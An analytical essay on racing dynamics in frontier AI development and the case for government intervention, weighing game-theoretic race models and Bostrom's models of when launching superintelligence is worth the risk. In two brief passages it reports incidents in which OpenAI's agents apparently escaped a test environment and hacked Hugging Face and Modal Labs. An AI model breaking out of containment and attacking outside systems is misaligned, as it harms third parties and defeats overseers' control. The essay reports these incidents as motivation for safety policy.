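# Arguments for and against outside intervention in frontier AI development under competitive pressure

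## The question and the terms it uses

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work of building their successors. A handful of companies do most of that work, in close competition. On July 28, 2026, employees of several of them published a joint letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing the work down. Within days the letter had 1,324 signatures (Willison, 2026), including those of Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI.

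No law obliges these companies to train new models, and Amodei could cancel Anthropic's next training run without telling the government. The signatories explained their request by saying that each company, and each country, is "under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. If that is right, the companies may want an outcome that none of them can reach by its own choice, and reaching it would take external intervention. External intervention here means binding action by a government, court or treaty body that changes how fast, or in what way, companies develop frontier AI. The question is whether a very large prize, which one company might win within a few years, justifies such action.

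### Who competes, and for what

In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin (2026) counts four top US companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Meta also builds frontier models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that Chinese companies are closing the gap with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

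Part of the prize is money. Kahn (2026) reported that in August 2026 Anthropic was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the company listed its shares in November at a valuation of $1.3 trillion. That is twenty times the August revenue figure, so investors were paying mostly for what they expected the company to earn later.

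The rest of the prize is harder to estimate. It would come from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own more capable successors with little or no human work. The first company to achieve this might pull ahead faster than its rivals could follow. In June 2026 Anthropic said that nobody had reached that point (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). By September, Amodei (2026) had written in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the process was starting across the industry. Recursive self-improvement runs on compute, the computing power that companies use to train and run AI models. Outsiders might be able to measure compute, and one current proposal would cap the share of it that a company may use for research and development.

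### Why no company wants to slow down alone

In a collective-action problem, every member of a group would be better off if they all held back, but each has something to gain by not doing so. For example, suppose two companies, A and B, can each either develop carefully, by testing at length and delaying a release when the tests go badly, or hurry. The table uses invented numbers to show each company's expected profit, in billions of dollars, after subtracting its own losses from accidents.

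| | B is careful | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 1, B gets 8 |
| A hurries | A gets 8, B gets 1 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

If B is careful, A gets 6 by being careful too and 8 by hurrying. If B hurries, A gets 1 by being careful and 3 by hurrying. A gets 2 more by hurrying in either case, and the same is true for B, so both hurry. Each then gets 3, when each would have got 6 if both had been careful. Neither has gained ground on the other, and both have built riskier systems.

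The general form comes from Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, a paper written at OpenAI. Let *p* be the probability, in A's eyes, that B will be careful. Then A should be careful when

*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*

where *a* is A's payoff if both are careful, *b* its payoff if only A is careful, *c* its payoff if only A hurries, and *d* its payoff if both hurry. With the numbers above, the left side comes to 5*p* + 1 and the right side to 5*p* + 3, so no amount of trust in B would make care worthwhile.

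Small changes to the payoffs can change that. If customers shun a product that skipped its tests, hurrying past a careful rival might bring 5 instead of 8. The right side then falls to 2*p* + 3, and A should be careful if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to be careful. Openness and promises might be enough to keep companies in that position careful. If hurrying past a careful rival still brings 8, something has to alter the payoffs, and a fine of 3 on any company that hurries would do it. Hurrying would then bring 5 against a careful rival and 0 against a hurrying one, while care would bring 6 and 1. If the threat of the fine makes both companies careful, neither has to pay it.

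Askell and colleagues acknowledge that real development is more complicated than this. A company can take more or less care, may neglect safety without meaning to, and may be unable to tell whether a rival has kept its word. However, companies deal with each other repeatedly and can reward good conduct or retaliate against bad, so a table with a single round makes cooperation look harder than it usually is. These incentives depend on later rounds, which a race with a decisive finish may not have.

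A race is short if the final prize, divided by the number of years needed to win it, far exceeds what the companies gain each year along the way, and long otherwise. A prize of $1 trillion that takes four years to win comes to $250 billion a year. If the companies earn $20 billion a year in the meantime, the race is short, and a shortcut to the prize can be worth more than years of ordinary business. If the same prize took a hundred years to win, it would come to only $10 billion a year, and the race would be long.

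The level of risk also matters. If rushing carries very little risk, everyone may be better off with fast development. If rushing is so likely to cause a disaster that it would probably ruin the company responsible, companies already have enough reason to be careful. Formal models of races include a dilemma zone between these extremes, where everyone would be better off developing safely but competition selects unsafe development.

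None of this yet shows that a government should step in, because the table doesn't include the public's payoffs. Askell and colleagues point out that a price war is also a collective-action problem, but one that benefits customers. Antitrust law, which forbids competitors to agree to restrain trade, for example by limiting output, exists partly to keep companies from escaping such problems. Conversely, if both companies earned 7 when both hurried, neither would object to the race, but it could still put the public at serious risk. The companies' regret about racing is therefore weaker evidence for intervention than it may seem. It shows that they might welcome a rule, but whether the public needs one depends on how the race affects everyone else.

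### Alone, together, or under a binding rule

A company can slow down on its own. Kahn reported that OpenAI paused training for two weeks after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later models. Häggström (2026) quotes this promise in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* and finds it almost absurdly small. Judging by the table, such promises tend to be small because the company making one takes on the whole disadvantage while its rivals remain free to carry on.

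Companies can also agree to slow down together, which spreads the burden but raises problems of law and verification. A joint pause looks much like an agreement to limit output, and Felstead warns that antitrust law might prevent it. Verification means checking that a company or country is keeping to an agreed limit. For this, Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access to an AI company's work similar to an employee's. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) defines that access as covering internal systems, staff and documents. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for such access because the trouble behind the Hugging Face break-in arose well before there was a finished model to test.

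External intervention differs from both because a company cannot leave when leaving becomes profitable. A government could help companies cooperate by relaxing antitrust law for safety agreements, but this would not require any company to cooperate, so it is not external intervention in the sense used here. Amodei's plan uses all three arrangements. Anthropic admits embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else, companies in democratic countries then coordinate with government support, and governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian states.

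People who want a slowdown also disagree about how much of one. Pacing means limiting how soon companies develop AI above a given capability, without stopping all development. A pause is a temporary halt to improving the capabilities of frontier models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) favors pacing and calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international deal. They disagree largely because their guesses differ about how long safety research will take. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, while Lifland thinks the work needs many years.

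### The argument for intervention

The case for external intervention rests on five premises, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

1. The prize is large and near. Revenue and share prices bear on its size. Nearness is a matter for measurements of how fast AI is improving and how much AI research it already does, and for forecasts. Some of those are startling: Hashim and colleagues quote the safety researcher Paul Christiano as giving about a one-third chance of superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability, within a year. Nearness matters because customers and courts punish carelessness only after it has done harm. If one company could leap years ahead, Askell and colleagues argue, market pressure and liability may do little to restrain it.

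2. Companies buy speed with safety. Safety work need not be useless to progress for this to hold. It only has to add less speed than the same money would add elsewhere. Formal models show when the trade is tempting, experiments and war games show whether people make it, and company records show whether companies have. Amodei describes a force pulling the other way. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices won them over, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

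3. Part of the harm falls on outsiders. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, Axios reported. The damage was small. For a large disaster a court could make the developer pay only what it owns, which gives every developer a reason to discount losses bigger than itself. The evidence here comes from incident reports, and from economic models that set the expected harm against the cost of delay.

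4. Companies cannot hold back together unaided. Legal analysis and the record of voluntary promises both bear on this. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, argue that a company cannot credibly promise to keep up its safety standards without outside enforcement, because shareholders will press it to cut corners once a rival gains ground. The American nuclear industry looks like a counterexample. It inspects its own plants through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a body with a good reputation. But Askell and colleagues suggest that the institute may work because a government regulator stands behind it with real penalties, and in that case the industry had help.

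5. Some available intervention would do better than none. The word "available" carries a lot of weight. The comparison has to be with a law that a real legislature could pass and a real agency could enforce, so the evidence lies in detailed policy designs, in earlier attempts to slow a technology, and in what regulators have managed so far with AI. Badly designed rules can increase risk, Askell and colleagues warn, and AI companies can relocate fairly easily.

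Someone could accept the first four premises and still oppose intervention, since they establish a problem but leave open whether any government can improve matters. Supporters of intervention usually reply with the example of drug companies, which also compete but seldom race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and market pressure together have raised minimum safety standards. The comparison is encouraging but limited, because a drug regulator can keep an unproven product away from patients until the trials are done, while an AI system can do damage inside the company building it, or escape from there, before anyone has applied to sell it.

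### The main objections

Delay would postpone the benefits of AI. Amodei, who advocates slowing down, counts cures for most major diseases within five to ten years among those benefits. A country that restrains its own companies may also hand the lead to a rival, which for American policymakers means China. Some critics expect regulation to protect the incumbents who help to write it, and Hashim and colleagues report a public statement accusing Anthropic of lobbying for "self-serving regulation." Others fear what a government would do with power over AI. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" when the company would not let the military use its models for mass surveillance at home or for weapons that act without human control. The period may also not be short. Askell and colleagues wrote in 2019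 that the case for a definite finish line was speculative and that companies might instead compete indefinitely to stay ahead.

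## Game theory: when a short race leads to unsafe development

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race for powerful AI, because there was no good data on a real one. The results give some support to both sides of the argument about intervention. If one competitor can win a large prize soon, those who ignore safety tend to win it. But a safety rule helps only when the risk of disaster is within a certain range, and it does harm when the risk is below that range. The width of the range depends heavily on whose losses are counted.

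### How the model works

Two companies race to finish development that takes *W* rounds of safe work. The first to finish wins a prize, *B*, which they split if they tie. In each round they also share a smaller gain, *b*, from selling what they have built so far, divided in proportion to their speeds. Each company chooses safe or unsafe work every round. Safe work costs *c* and moves at speed 1. Unsafe work avoids that cost and moves at a speed *s* greater than 1, so a company that always works unsafely needs only *W*/*s* rounds. If *W* is 100 and *s* is 1.5, it finishes in 67 rounds.

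A company that works unsafely throughout has a probability *p* of a disaster that destroys everything it has earned. Working unsafely half the time halves that risk. In each round, there is also a chance *f* that someone discovers the company's unsafe work. Its products then earn nothing that round, but it stays in the race and can still win the prize *B*.

Han and colleagues model a population of 100 companies that meet in pairs. Some companies are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others are conditionally safe, meaning they start safely and then copy what their rival did in the previous round. Every so often, one company copies another's strategy rather than calculating its own best move, and it is more likely to do so if the other is earning more. Competition selects safety over unsafety if a lone safe company in an unsafe population is more likely to spread its strategy than a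 lone unsafe company in a safe one. In a large population, this happens when safety is risk-dominant, meaning it earns more than unsafety against a rival that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe.

### Two thresholds in a short race

The race is short when *B*/*W*, the prize per round, is far above *b*, the market's value per round. In the paper's main example, *B* is 10,000 and *W* is 100, so the prize is worth 100 per round, while *b* is 4. The market and the cost of safety then have little effect, and both thresholds depend only on the prize.

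Suppose both companies are safe. They finish together after *W* rounds and each gets half the prize, or *B*/2*W* per round. If both are unsafe they also finish together, but in *W*/*s* rounds, so each gets *sB*/2*W* per round and keeps it with probability 1 − *p*. Both are better off safe when

*B*/2*W* > (1 − *p*) × *sB*/2*W*, which simplifies to *p* > 1 − 1/*s*

What competition selects is another matter. A safe company gets half the prize against a safe rival and none of it against an unsafe one. An unsafe company gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half of it against an unsafe one, provided that it avoids disaster. So competition selects safety when

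*B*/2*W* > (1 − *p*) × (*sB*/*W* + *sB*/2*W*), which simplifies to *p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*)

The 3 comes from the two encounters, in which the unsafe company collects three half-prizes in total and the safe company collects one. If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work, the thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. The table gives each company's expected share of the prize per round at three levels of risk, using the figures above.

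| Probability of disaster | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50 | 67.5 | 135 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 50 | 30 | 60 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 7.5 | 15 | 0 |

Han and colleagues call the range above 0.78 the compliance zone. Safe companies outperform unsafe ones there without any help, and a rule adds little. The range between 0.33 and 0.78 is the dilemma zone. At 0.6, for example, each company would earn 50 if both were safe, but competition drives both to be unsafe and each earns 30. A rule that kept both safe would raise their earnings by two-thirds.

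When the risk is below 0.33, the model is in the innovation zone, where regulation lowers welfare. At a risk of 0.1, two unsafe companies get 67.5 each, and a rule that forced them to be safe would reduce that by about a quarter. Han and colleagues stress this result. They find that welfare is highest where risk is low and the gain in speed is large, and that a misplaced safety rule also lowers welfare the most there.

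The dilemma zone also contains two different situations that the imitation test does not distinguish. At a risk of 0.6, a company that was certain its rival would be safe would still do better by being unsafe, with a payoff of 60 instead of 50. At 0.7, being unsafe would bring only 45, so the company would rather be safe as long as it could trust its rival. The boundary between the two situations is at a risk of 1 − 1/(2*s*), or 0.67 in this example. Verified promises might be enough to keep both companies safe above that boundary, but only a change in the payoffs would do so below it.

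Retaliation doesn't help in a short race because it comes too late to change who wins the prize. A conditionally safe company that meets an unsafe one falls half a step behind in the first round, then matches its rival's speed but never catches up. The thresholds are therefore the same for conditionally safe companies as for those that are always safe.

Detection, as modeled, doesn't help either. A company that is found out loses its share of one round's market, which is at most 4 in the example, while the prize is worth 100 a round. Han and colleagues also tried a version in which the company keeps losing its market share for many rounds, and the short-race results stayed the same. To change them, a penalty would have to put the prize itself at risk. Suppose we vary their model so that an unsafe company has a chance *q* of being disqualified from the prize. At a risk of 0.6, competition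 would select safety once *q* passed 0.44, even if the safe rival gained nothing from the disqualification. A fine proportional to this year's sales is therefore a much weaker threat than the loss of a license to operate the finished system.

### In a long race, companies may be too careful

The race is long when *b* is far above *B*/*W*. With a million rounds instead of 100, the same prize is worth one-hundredth of a unit per round, and companies earn most of their income from their current products. Han and colleagues find that safe and conditionally safe companies dominate the long race over a wide range of risks, including a risk of 0.6, at which unsafe companies take over the short race.

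If *b* = 4 and *c* = 1 again, and nobody ever detects unsafe work, two safe companies earn 1 each per round, which is half the market less the cost of safety. Two unsafe companies earn 2(1 − *p*) each, so both are better off unsafe if the risk is below 0.5. Yet competition selects conditional safety over unsafety as soon as the risk passes 0.25, because one slow round out of a million loses a company almost nothing, while retaliation lasts for the rest of the race. Between 0.25 and 0.5, companies are more careful than is good for their own profits. This is the long-race version of the dilemma, and Han and colleagues conclude that policy in this range should encourage risk-taking.

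Detection now matters a great deal, and speed hardly at all. If unsafe work is caught half the time, two unsafe companies earn only 1.5 each before accounting for the risk of disaster. Always-safe companies then outcompete unsafe ones at every level of risk, even below 0.33, where two companies would still earn more if both were unsafe. More monitoring therefore makes companies safer but reduces their earnings when the risk is low or moderate. When the risk is high, Han and colleagues find that an intermediate amount of monitoring gives the best result.

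The advice to encourage risk-taking is less well supported than the short-race thresholds. Part of it depends on the payoff formula, which assigns no risk of disaster to a conditionally safe company that faces an unsafe rival, even though the company copies the rival's unsafe work in every round after the first. If the company bore the same risk as its rival, competition would select conditional safety only above 0.5 in the example without detection. That is also where safety becomes better for both companies, so the excess caution would disappear. More importantly, the analysis has so far considered only what is better for the companies.

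### Counting the harm to everyone else

In the basic model, a disaster ruins only the unsafe company. Han and colleagues also consider a version in which a safe rival loses some or all of its earnings too. In a short race this change makes no difference, because a company that has already lost the prize has little else to lose. In both versions, a disaster harms only companies in the race.

The following extension, which is not in their paper, adds a harm *H* that falls on outsiders whenever unsafe development ends in disaster. The two companies and the public together now get *B*/*W* per round if both companies are safe, and (1 − *p*) × *sB*/*W* − *p* × *sH*/*W* if both are unsafe. Safety is better for everyone taken together when

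*p* > (1 − 1/*s*) / (1 + *H*/*B*)

If the harm to outsiders is nine times the prize and *s* is 1.5, the lower threshold falls from 0.33 to 0.033. The upper threshold stays at 0.78 because the companies don't bear *H* and so don't respond to it. The dilemma zone then covers about three-quarters of all possible risks. A race with a one-in-ten chance of disaster is well within that zone, even though it looks like healthy innovation to the companies.

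An opponent of regulation can fairly reply that outsiders also gain from success. If those gains are *G*, the ratio in the formula becomes *H*/(*B* + *G*), and if *G* is also nine times the prize, the threshold rises back to 0.18. By this arithmetic, a risk of one in ten would then be worth taking. But the arithmetic assumes that equal benefits can cancel a catastrophe as they would an ordinary loss, and many people would reject that assumption for a disaster that a society could not recover from.

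Han and colleagues also make a less visible assumption about time. They average payoffs over rounds, so a prize that arrives one and a half times as fast is worth one and a half times as much. That makes sense for a company that goes straight on to another race of the same kind, but less sense if the prize comes only once. If one adds up the total payoff instead, two safe companies get *B*/2 each and two unsafe companies get (1 − *p*) × *B*/2 each, so safety is better for both at any risk above zero. The innovation zone therefore depends entirely on the value of arriving early. Even then, competition would still select unsafe work up to a risk of two-thirds.

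Other simplifications make the case for regulation look too strong. In the model, safe companies never have disasters. If careful development still led to disaster one time in five, the lower threshold at *s* = 1.5 would rise from 0.33 to 0.47, because a rule would reduce risk by less. Han and colleagues mention two further gaps: unsafe behavior might lengthen the race if it came to light, for instance by damaging public trust, and general AI might require several races of different lengths.

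A model of imitation in a population of 100 is also a poor fit for a handful of companies that may run the decisive race only once. The test of risk dominance is still somewhat useful there, since it shows what a company should do if it has no idea whether its rival will be safe. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) found that real people respond more to a rival's last move than the basic model predicts.

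### More companies, and unequal ones

Adding competitors to a short race leaves the lower threshold where it was and raises the upper one. With *N* companies, competition selects safety only when

*p* > 1 − 1/(*N* × (1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/*N*) × *s*)

For five companies and *s* = 1.5, this comes to 0.94. A larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe company, and one is enough to take the prize from the rest. The compliance zone, where companies choose safety without intervention, shrinks almost to nothing. If the harm to outsiders is again nine times the prize, the dilemma zone for five companies runs from 0.033 to 0.94.

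All the companies in these calculations are alike, and each is equally likely to meet any rival. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, placed the same game on networks, where each player competes only with those it is linked to. On a square grid, where everyone has four neighbors, almost nothing changed. On networks where a few players have very many links and most have few, unsafe play fell sharply at nearly all levels of risk, in both short and long races. It fell further when a player's neighbors also tended to be linked to each other.

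Cimpeanu and colleagues conclude that a world of unequal firms and nations may need less regulation than the original model implies, and that a regulator may be able to change everyone's behavior by concentrating on a well-chosen minority. The second conclusion fits frontier AI better than the first. Their populations had between 100 and 1,024 players, so one well-connected player could set an example for dozens of others. But frontier companies nearly all compete directly with one another, which is much closer to the original model, where no player is better connected than another.

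### When each team chooses how much risk to take

In the model of Han and colleagues, a company is either safe or unsafe in a given round. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets each team choose any level of safety from 0 to 1. Each team also has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The project succeeds with a probability equal to that team's safety level. Otherwise there is a disaster, and every team gets a payoff of 0.

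If the race ends without a disaster, the winner gets 1 and the losers get 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. Teams cut corners because they dislike losing, and all of them would choose full safety if they didn't mind who won. Unlike in Han and colleagues' model, no team is shifting harm onto others, since everyone suffers equally from a disaster.

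The calculation is easiest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If *n* teams have all chosen the same safety level and one lowers its level by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth the safety level times *e*. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when the safety level is μ/(*en*). More teams and more enmity both reduce safety, while a larger μ increases it, because differences in capability then outweigh anything a team could gain by lowering its safety level.

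Armstrong and colleagues also solve the game for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The values in the table come from their formulas with μ = 1.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% risk of disaster | 80% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% |

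Halving the enmity between two teams lowers the risk in every row. The risk falls from 50% to zero when no team knows anyone's capability, but only from 67% to 56% when each team knows its own. To reduce enmity, Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. Having fewer teams also usually lowers the risk. But when teams know only their own capability and skill matters much more than skimping on safety, adding teams lowers the risk, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

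Surprisingly, teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Whether it is safer for them to know only their own capability (private knowledge) or everyone's (full knowledge) depends on the circumstances. In the last column, where enmity is moderate, full knowledge is safer. But if μ is 2 and two teams are fully hostile, the risks are 0% with no knowledge, 33% with private knowledge and 42% with full knowledge. With full knowledge, a leader can see when a rival is close behind, which gives it a reason to skimp on safety that it would otherwise lack.

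### Races between states, and where the models disagree

If that result held generally, it would be awkward for supporters of transparency. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found that it depends on an assumption about luck. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues study two states and give the one behind some chance. State 1, with performance *k*₁, beats state 2, with performance *k*₂, with probability

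1/(1 + exp(−*m* × (*k*₁ − *k*₂)))

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. At *m* = 0 the result is a coin toss. At *m* = 6 a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning, and as *m* grows without limit the leader always wins.

When states' capabilities are public knowledge, states that find they are far apart compete less, because the one behind is unlikely to catch up. States that find they are close cut corners on safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the second effect outweighs the first only in very decisive races. In their main numerical example, with enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when *m* is above 6 and safer when it is below 6.

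Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages," and the United States, believing itself far behind, built in a hurry. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The case shows how the mechanism could work, but it doesn't test the model against other explanations.

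This disagreement affects what outside assessors should disclose. Embedded evaluators could tell a regulator whether a company is keeping to an agreed limit without telling its rivals how close the race is. Withholding that information from rivals may be worth the trouble if the race is extremely decisive, but if luck still matters, publishing more would probably ease the competitive pressure.

Decisiveness also affects the thresholds of Han and colleagues, who assume that an unsafe company always beats a safe one. Neither paper modifies this assumption, but if the unsafe company won only 65% of the time and the safe company took the prize otherwise, competition at *s* = 1.5 would select safety above a risk of 0.51 instead of 0.78. If hurrying did not improve the chance of winning, the upper threshold would drop to 0.33 and the dilemma zone would vanish. A large, near-term prize is therefore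 less dangerous if nobody can be sure that cutting corners will win it.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also examine a race in which the loser's work, like the winner's, can cause a disaster. Each side then controls only part of the risk, so each benefits less from its own caution and takes less care. This version seems closer to AI than the basic one, because a company can release or lose control of a dangerous system without leading the field.

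The models also differ on whether a close race is more dangerous than a lopsided one. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a close race makes the leader skimp on safety when capabilities are public. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn about a technology over time and can either deploy it early or wait until they understand it better. If enmity is moderate, or the state behind is not very capable, that state waits, and the danger comes when it catches up. If enmity is high and the state behind is fairly capable, it risks deploying a version it doesn't yet understand, and the shared risk falls when it catches up.

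So holding a rival back can reduce the danger or increase it. Staying well ahead works best when the rival is too weak to gamble or not very hostile. If the rival is capable and hostile, a lead may make it more reckless, which the policy is meant to prevent.

Stafford and colleagues also conclude that making a technology somewhat safer can raise the total risk, because a state that had been holding back may now think the most powerful version is worth deploying, and its rival may follow. Beyond a certain level of safety, this effect fades and further improvements reduce the risk. But the result weakens the claim that governments can leave the pace of development alone and just fund more safety research.

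The number of competitors also matters among companies. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). In the model, splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts spending toward speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe. Above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them, while in smaller markets the expected value is positive. Giving every firm more resources always brings the expected arrival of AGI forward, but whether it makes AGI riskier or safer depends on whether the market is above or below that critical size.

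Fernández Domingos and Han group this paper with Polborn's *Competitive Development of Dangerous Technologies* (2025) and the two models of races between states as work on how strategic competition can encourage risky deployment. Tan's *The Suicide Region* starts from a similar puzzle at the level of countries. Standard investment theory predicts that an investor facing extreme uncertainty will wait, yet the United States and China are speeding up.

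Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation, limits on resources, ways for firms to commit themselves, and a cautious public competitor can each improve welfare in some circumstances. Consolidation is the most contentious of these. It follows from models in which more competitors mean more danger, but it would require governments to permit, or even arrange, the concentration that antitrust law exists to prevent. It would also not address the concerns of people who fear a single powerful developer more than they fear a race.

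The models differ most on whether a safety rule can do harm. The model of Armstrong and colleagues gives no value to an earlier arrival, so a rule that made every team fully safe could not leave the teams worse off on average. The model of Han and colleagues multiplies the prize by the gain in speed, *s*, so such a rule could leave them worse off whenever the risk is below 1 − 1/*s*. Neither assumption is based on evidence about what would be lost if AI arrived a year later.

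## Economic models of what delay costs and what it buys

If powerful AI arrived a year later, people would lose a year of its benefits, including lives it would have saved. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) puts deaths from disease, aging and other causes at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. But waiting might also make a catastrophe less likely. Models of this trade-off give answers ranging from launching at once to waiting for decades, mostly because their builders count different things.

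### A break-even example

The figures here are an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose that 62 million people die each year, 8.2 billion are alive, and AI would prevent half of the deaths. A year's delay then costs 31 million lives, and a catastrophe that killed everyone would cost 8.2 billion. Delay saves more present lives than it costs if it cuts the probability of that catastrophe by more than

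31 million / 8.2 billion = 0.0038, or about 0.4 percentage points

If the risk starts at 10%, a year of safety work has to reduce it to 9.6% to justify the delay. If it starts at 1%, the work has to reduce it by more than a third. If it starts at 0.3%, a year's delay cannot be worthwhile, because there is too little risk to remove.

The threshold rises with the share of deaths that AI would prevent, from 0.08 points if it would prevent a tenth of them to 0.76 if it would prevent them all. The threshold also depends on what is delayed. Under a limit on training more capable models, people could still use existing models to develop new drugs, so some of the benefit might arrive on time. Bostrom doubts that AI short of superintelligence would lower death rates quickly, since new treatments must pass long trials and then reach patients around the world.

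What one counts matters even more.

| What counts | Cut in risk that justifies a year's delay, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Present lives, if AI prevents half of deaths | 0.4 |
| Years of life, if those AI saves live 10 more years and the average person has 40 left | 0.09 |
| Years of life, if AI raises life expectancy to 1,400 years and the risk is now 20% | 1.9 |
| All possible future people | 0.0000001 |

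The second row is lower than the first because most people who die in a given year are old. The last two rows follow from papers Bostrom wrote 23 years apart.

### Counting future people, or only those alive now

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) starts from the number of people who could live if humanity settled other stars. The Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, has about 10 trillion stars. If 10 billion people could live around each, every second of delay in settling them forfeits more than 10 trillion possible lives. But because galaxies last for billions of years, a delay of 10 million years forfeits at most about 1% of the total, while extinction forfeits all of it. Bostrom concludes that it would be worth delaying over 10 million years to lower existential risk by one percentage point, where existential risk is the risk that intelligent life from Earth dies out or permanently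 loses most of its potential.

This conclusion requires giving possible people the same weight as living ones. It also weakens the case for a pause that might never end, because a permanent pause could itself deprive humanity of most of its potential. By the same arithmetic, a pause that lowers the risk of extinction by one percentage point does more expected harm than good if it has a 2% chance of becoming permanent. Bostrom's later paper describes how that might happen: each time the launch date arrives, whoever is in charge decides that it is too soon.

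The 2026 paper counts only people who are already alive, and compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, everyone's yearly risk of death would fall to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, and *x* is the probability that launching kills everyone, then launching raises life expectancy when

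(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

That holds for any risk below 97%. If AI added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

A pause, however, is a choice between now and later. Bostrom therefore lets safety work reduce the risk over time. Let *p*₀ be the probability of catastrophe today, *r* the rate at which it falls, *m*₀ the yearly death rate before launch (1/40) and *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). The best number of years to wait is

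*T* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀ × (*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

or zero if this comes out negative. Both very slow and very fast safety progress favor a short wait. If the risk is 50% and falls by 1% a year, waiting gains too little to be worthwhile. If it falls by 90% a year, 1.7 years are enough. The table shows the best waits when the risk falls by 10% a year, with each row adding one assumption to the row above.

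| Assumptions | Risk starts at 20% | Risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Later years count for less, by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life after AI is twice as good | No wait | 6.7 years |
| Extra years are worth less to people who already have many | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

In the last row, the launch takes place while the chance of killing everyone is still about one in five.

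Bostrom assumes that people face the same risk of death every year, a simplification that affects these waits more than any of the refinements in the table. Under this assumption, a life expectancy of 40 years means that 2.5% of people die annually. The actual figure is 0.76%, or 62 million out of 8.2 billion, because most people alive today will die late in life. Putting 0.76% into the formula raises the best wait in the first cell from 8 months to about 11 years. That is somewhat too long, since today's population will die at a higher rate as it ages. But the finding that short delays are usually best clearly depends heavily on an assumption that overstates how many people would die during them.

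Readers who discussed *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong objected mainly to its values. Jan Kulveit argued that existing people care about more than their own healthy years, such as their children's survival. Others wrote that some outcomes are worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI, and that medicine might extend life without superintelligence. Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would justify a longer wait. On values, he replied that the paper explores one moral view without endorsing it overall, and that governments come closer to serving living citizens than to weighing all possible people equally. That is a fair description of governments, but it doesn't justify the short waits. The numbers in the 2003 argument are so large that anyone who gives possible future people even a little weight will accept a much longer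 delay.

### How much risk is economic growth worth?

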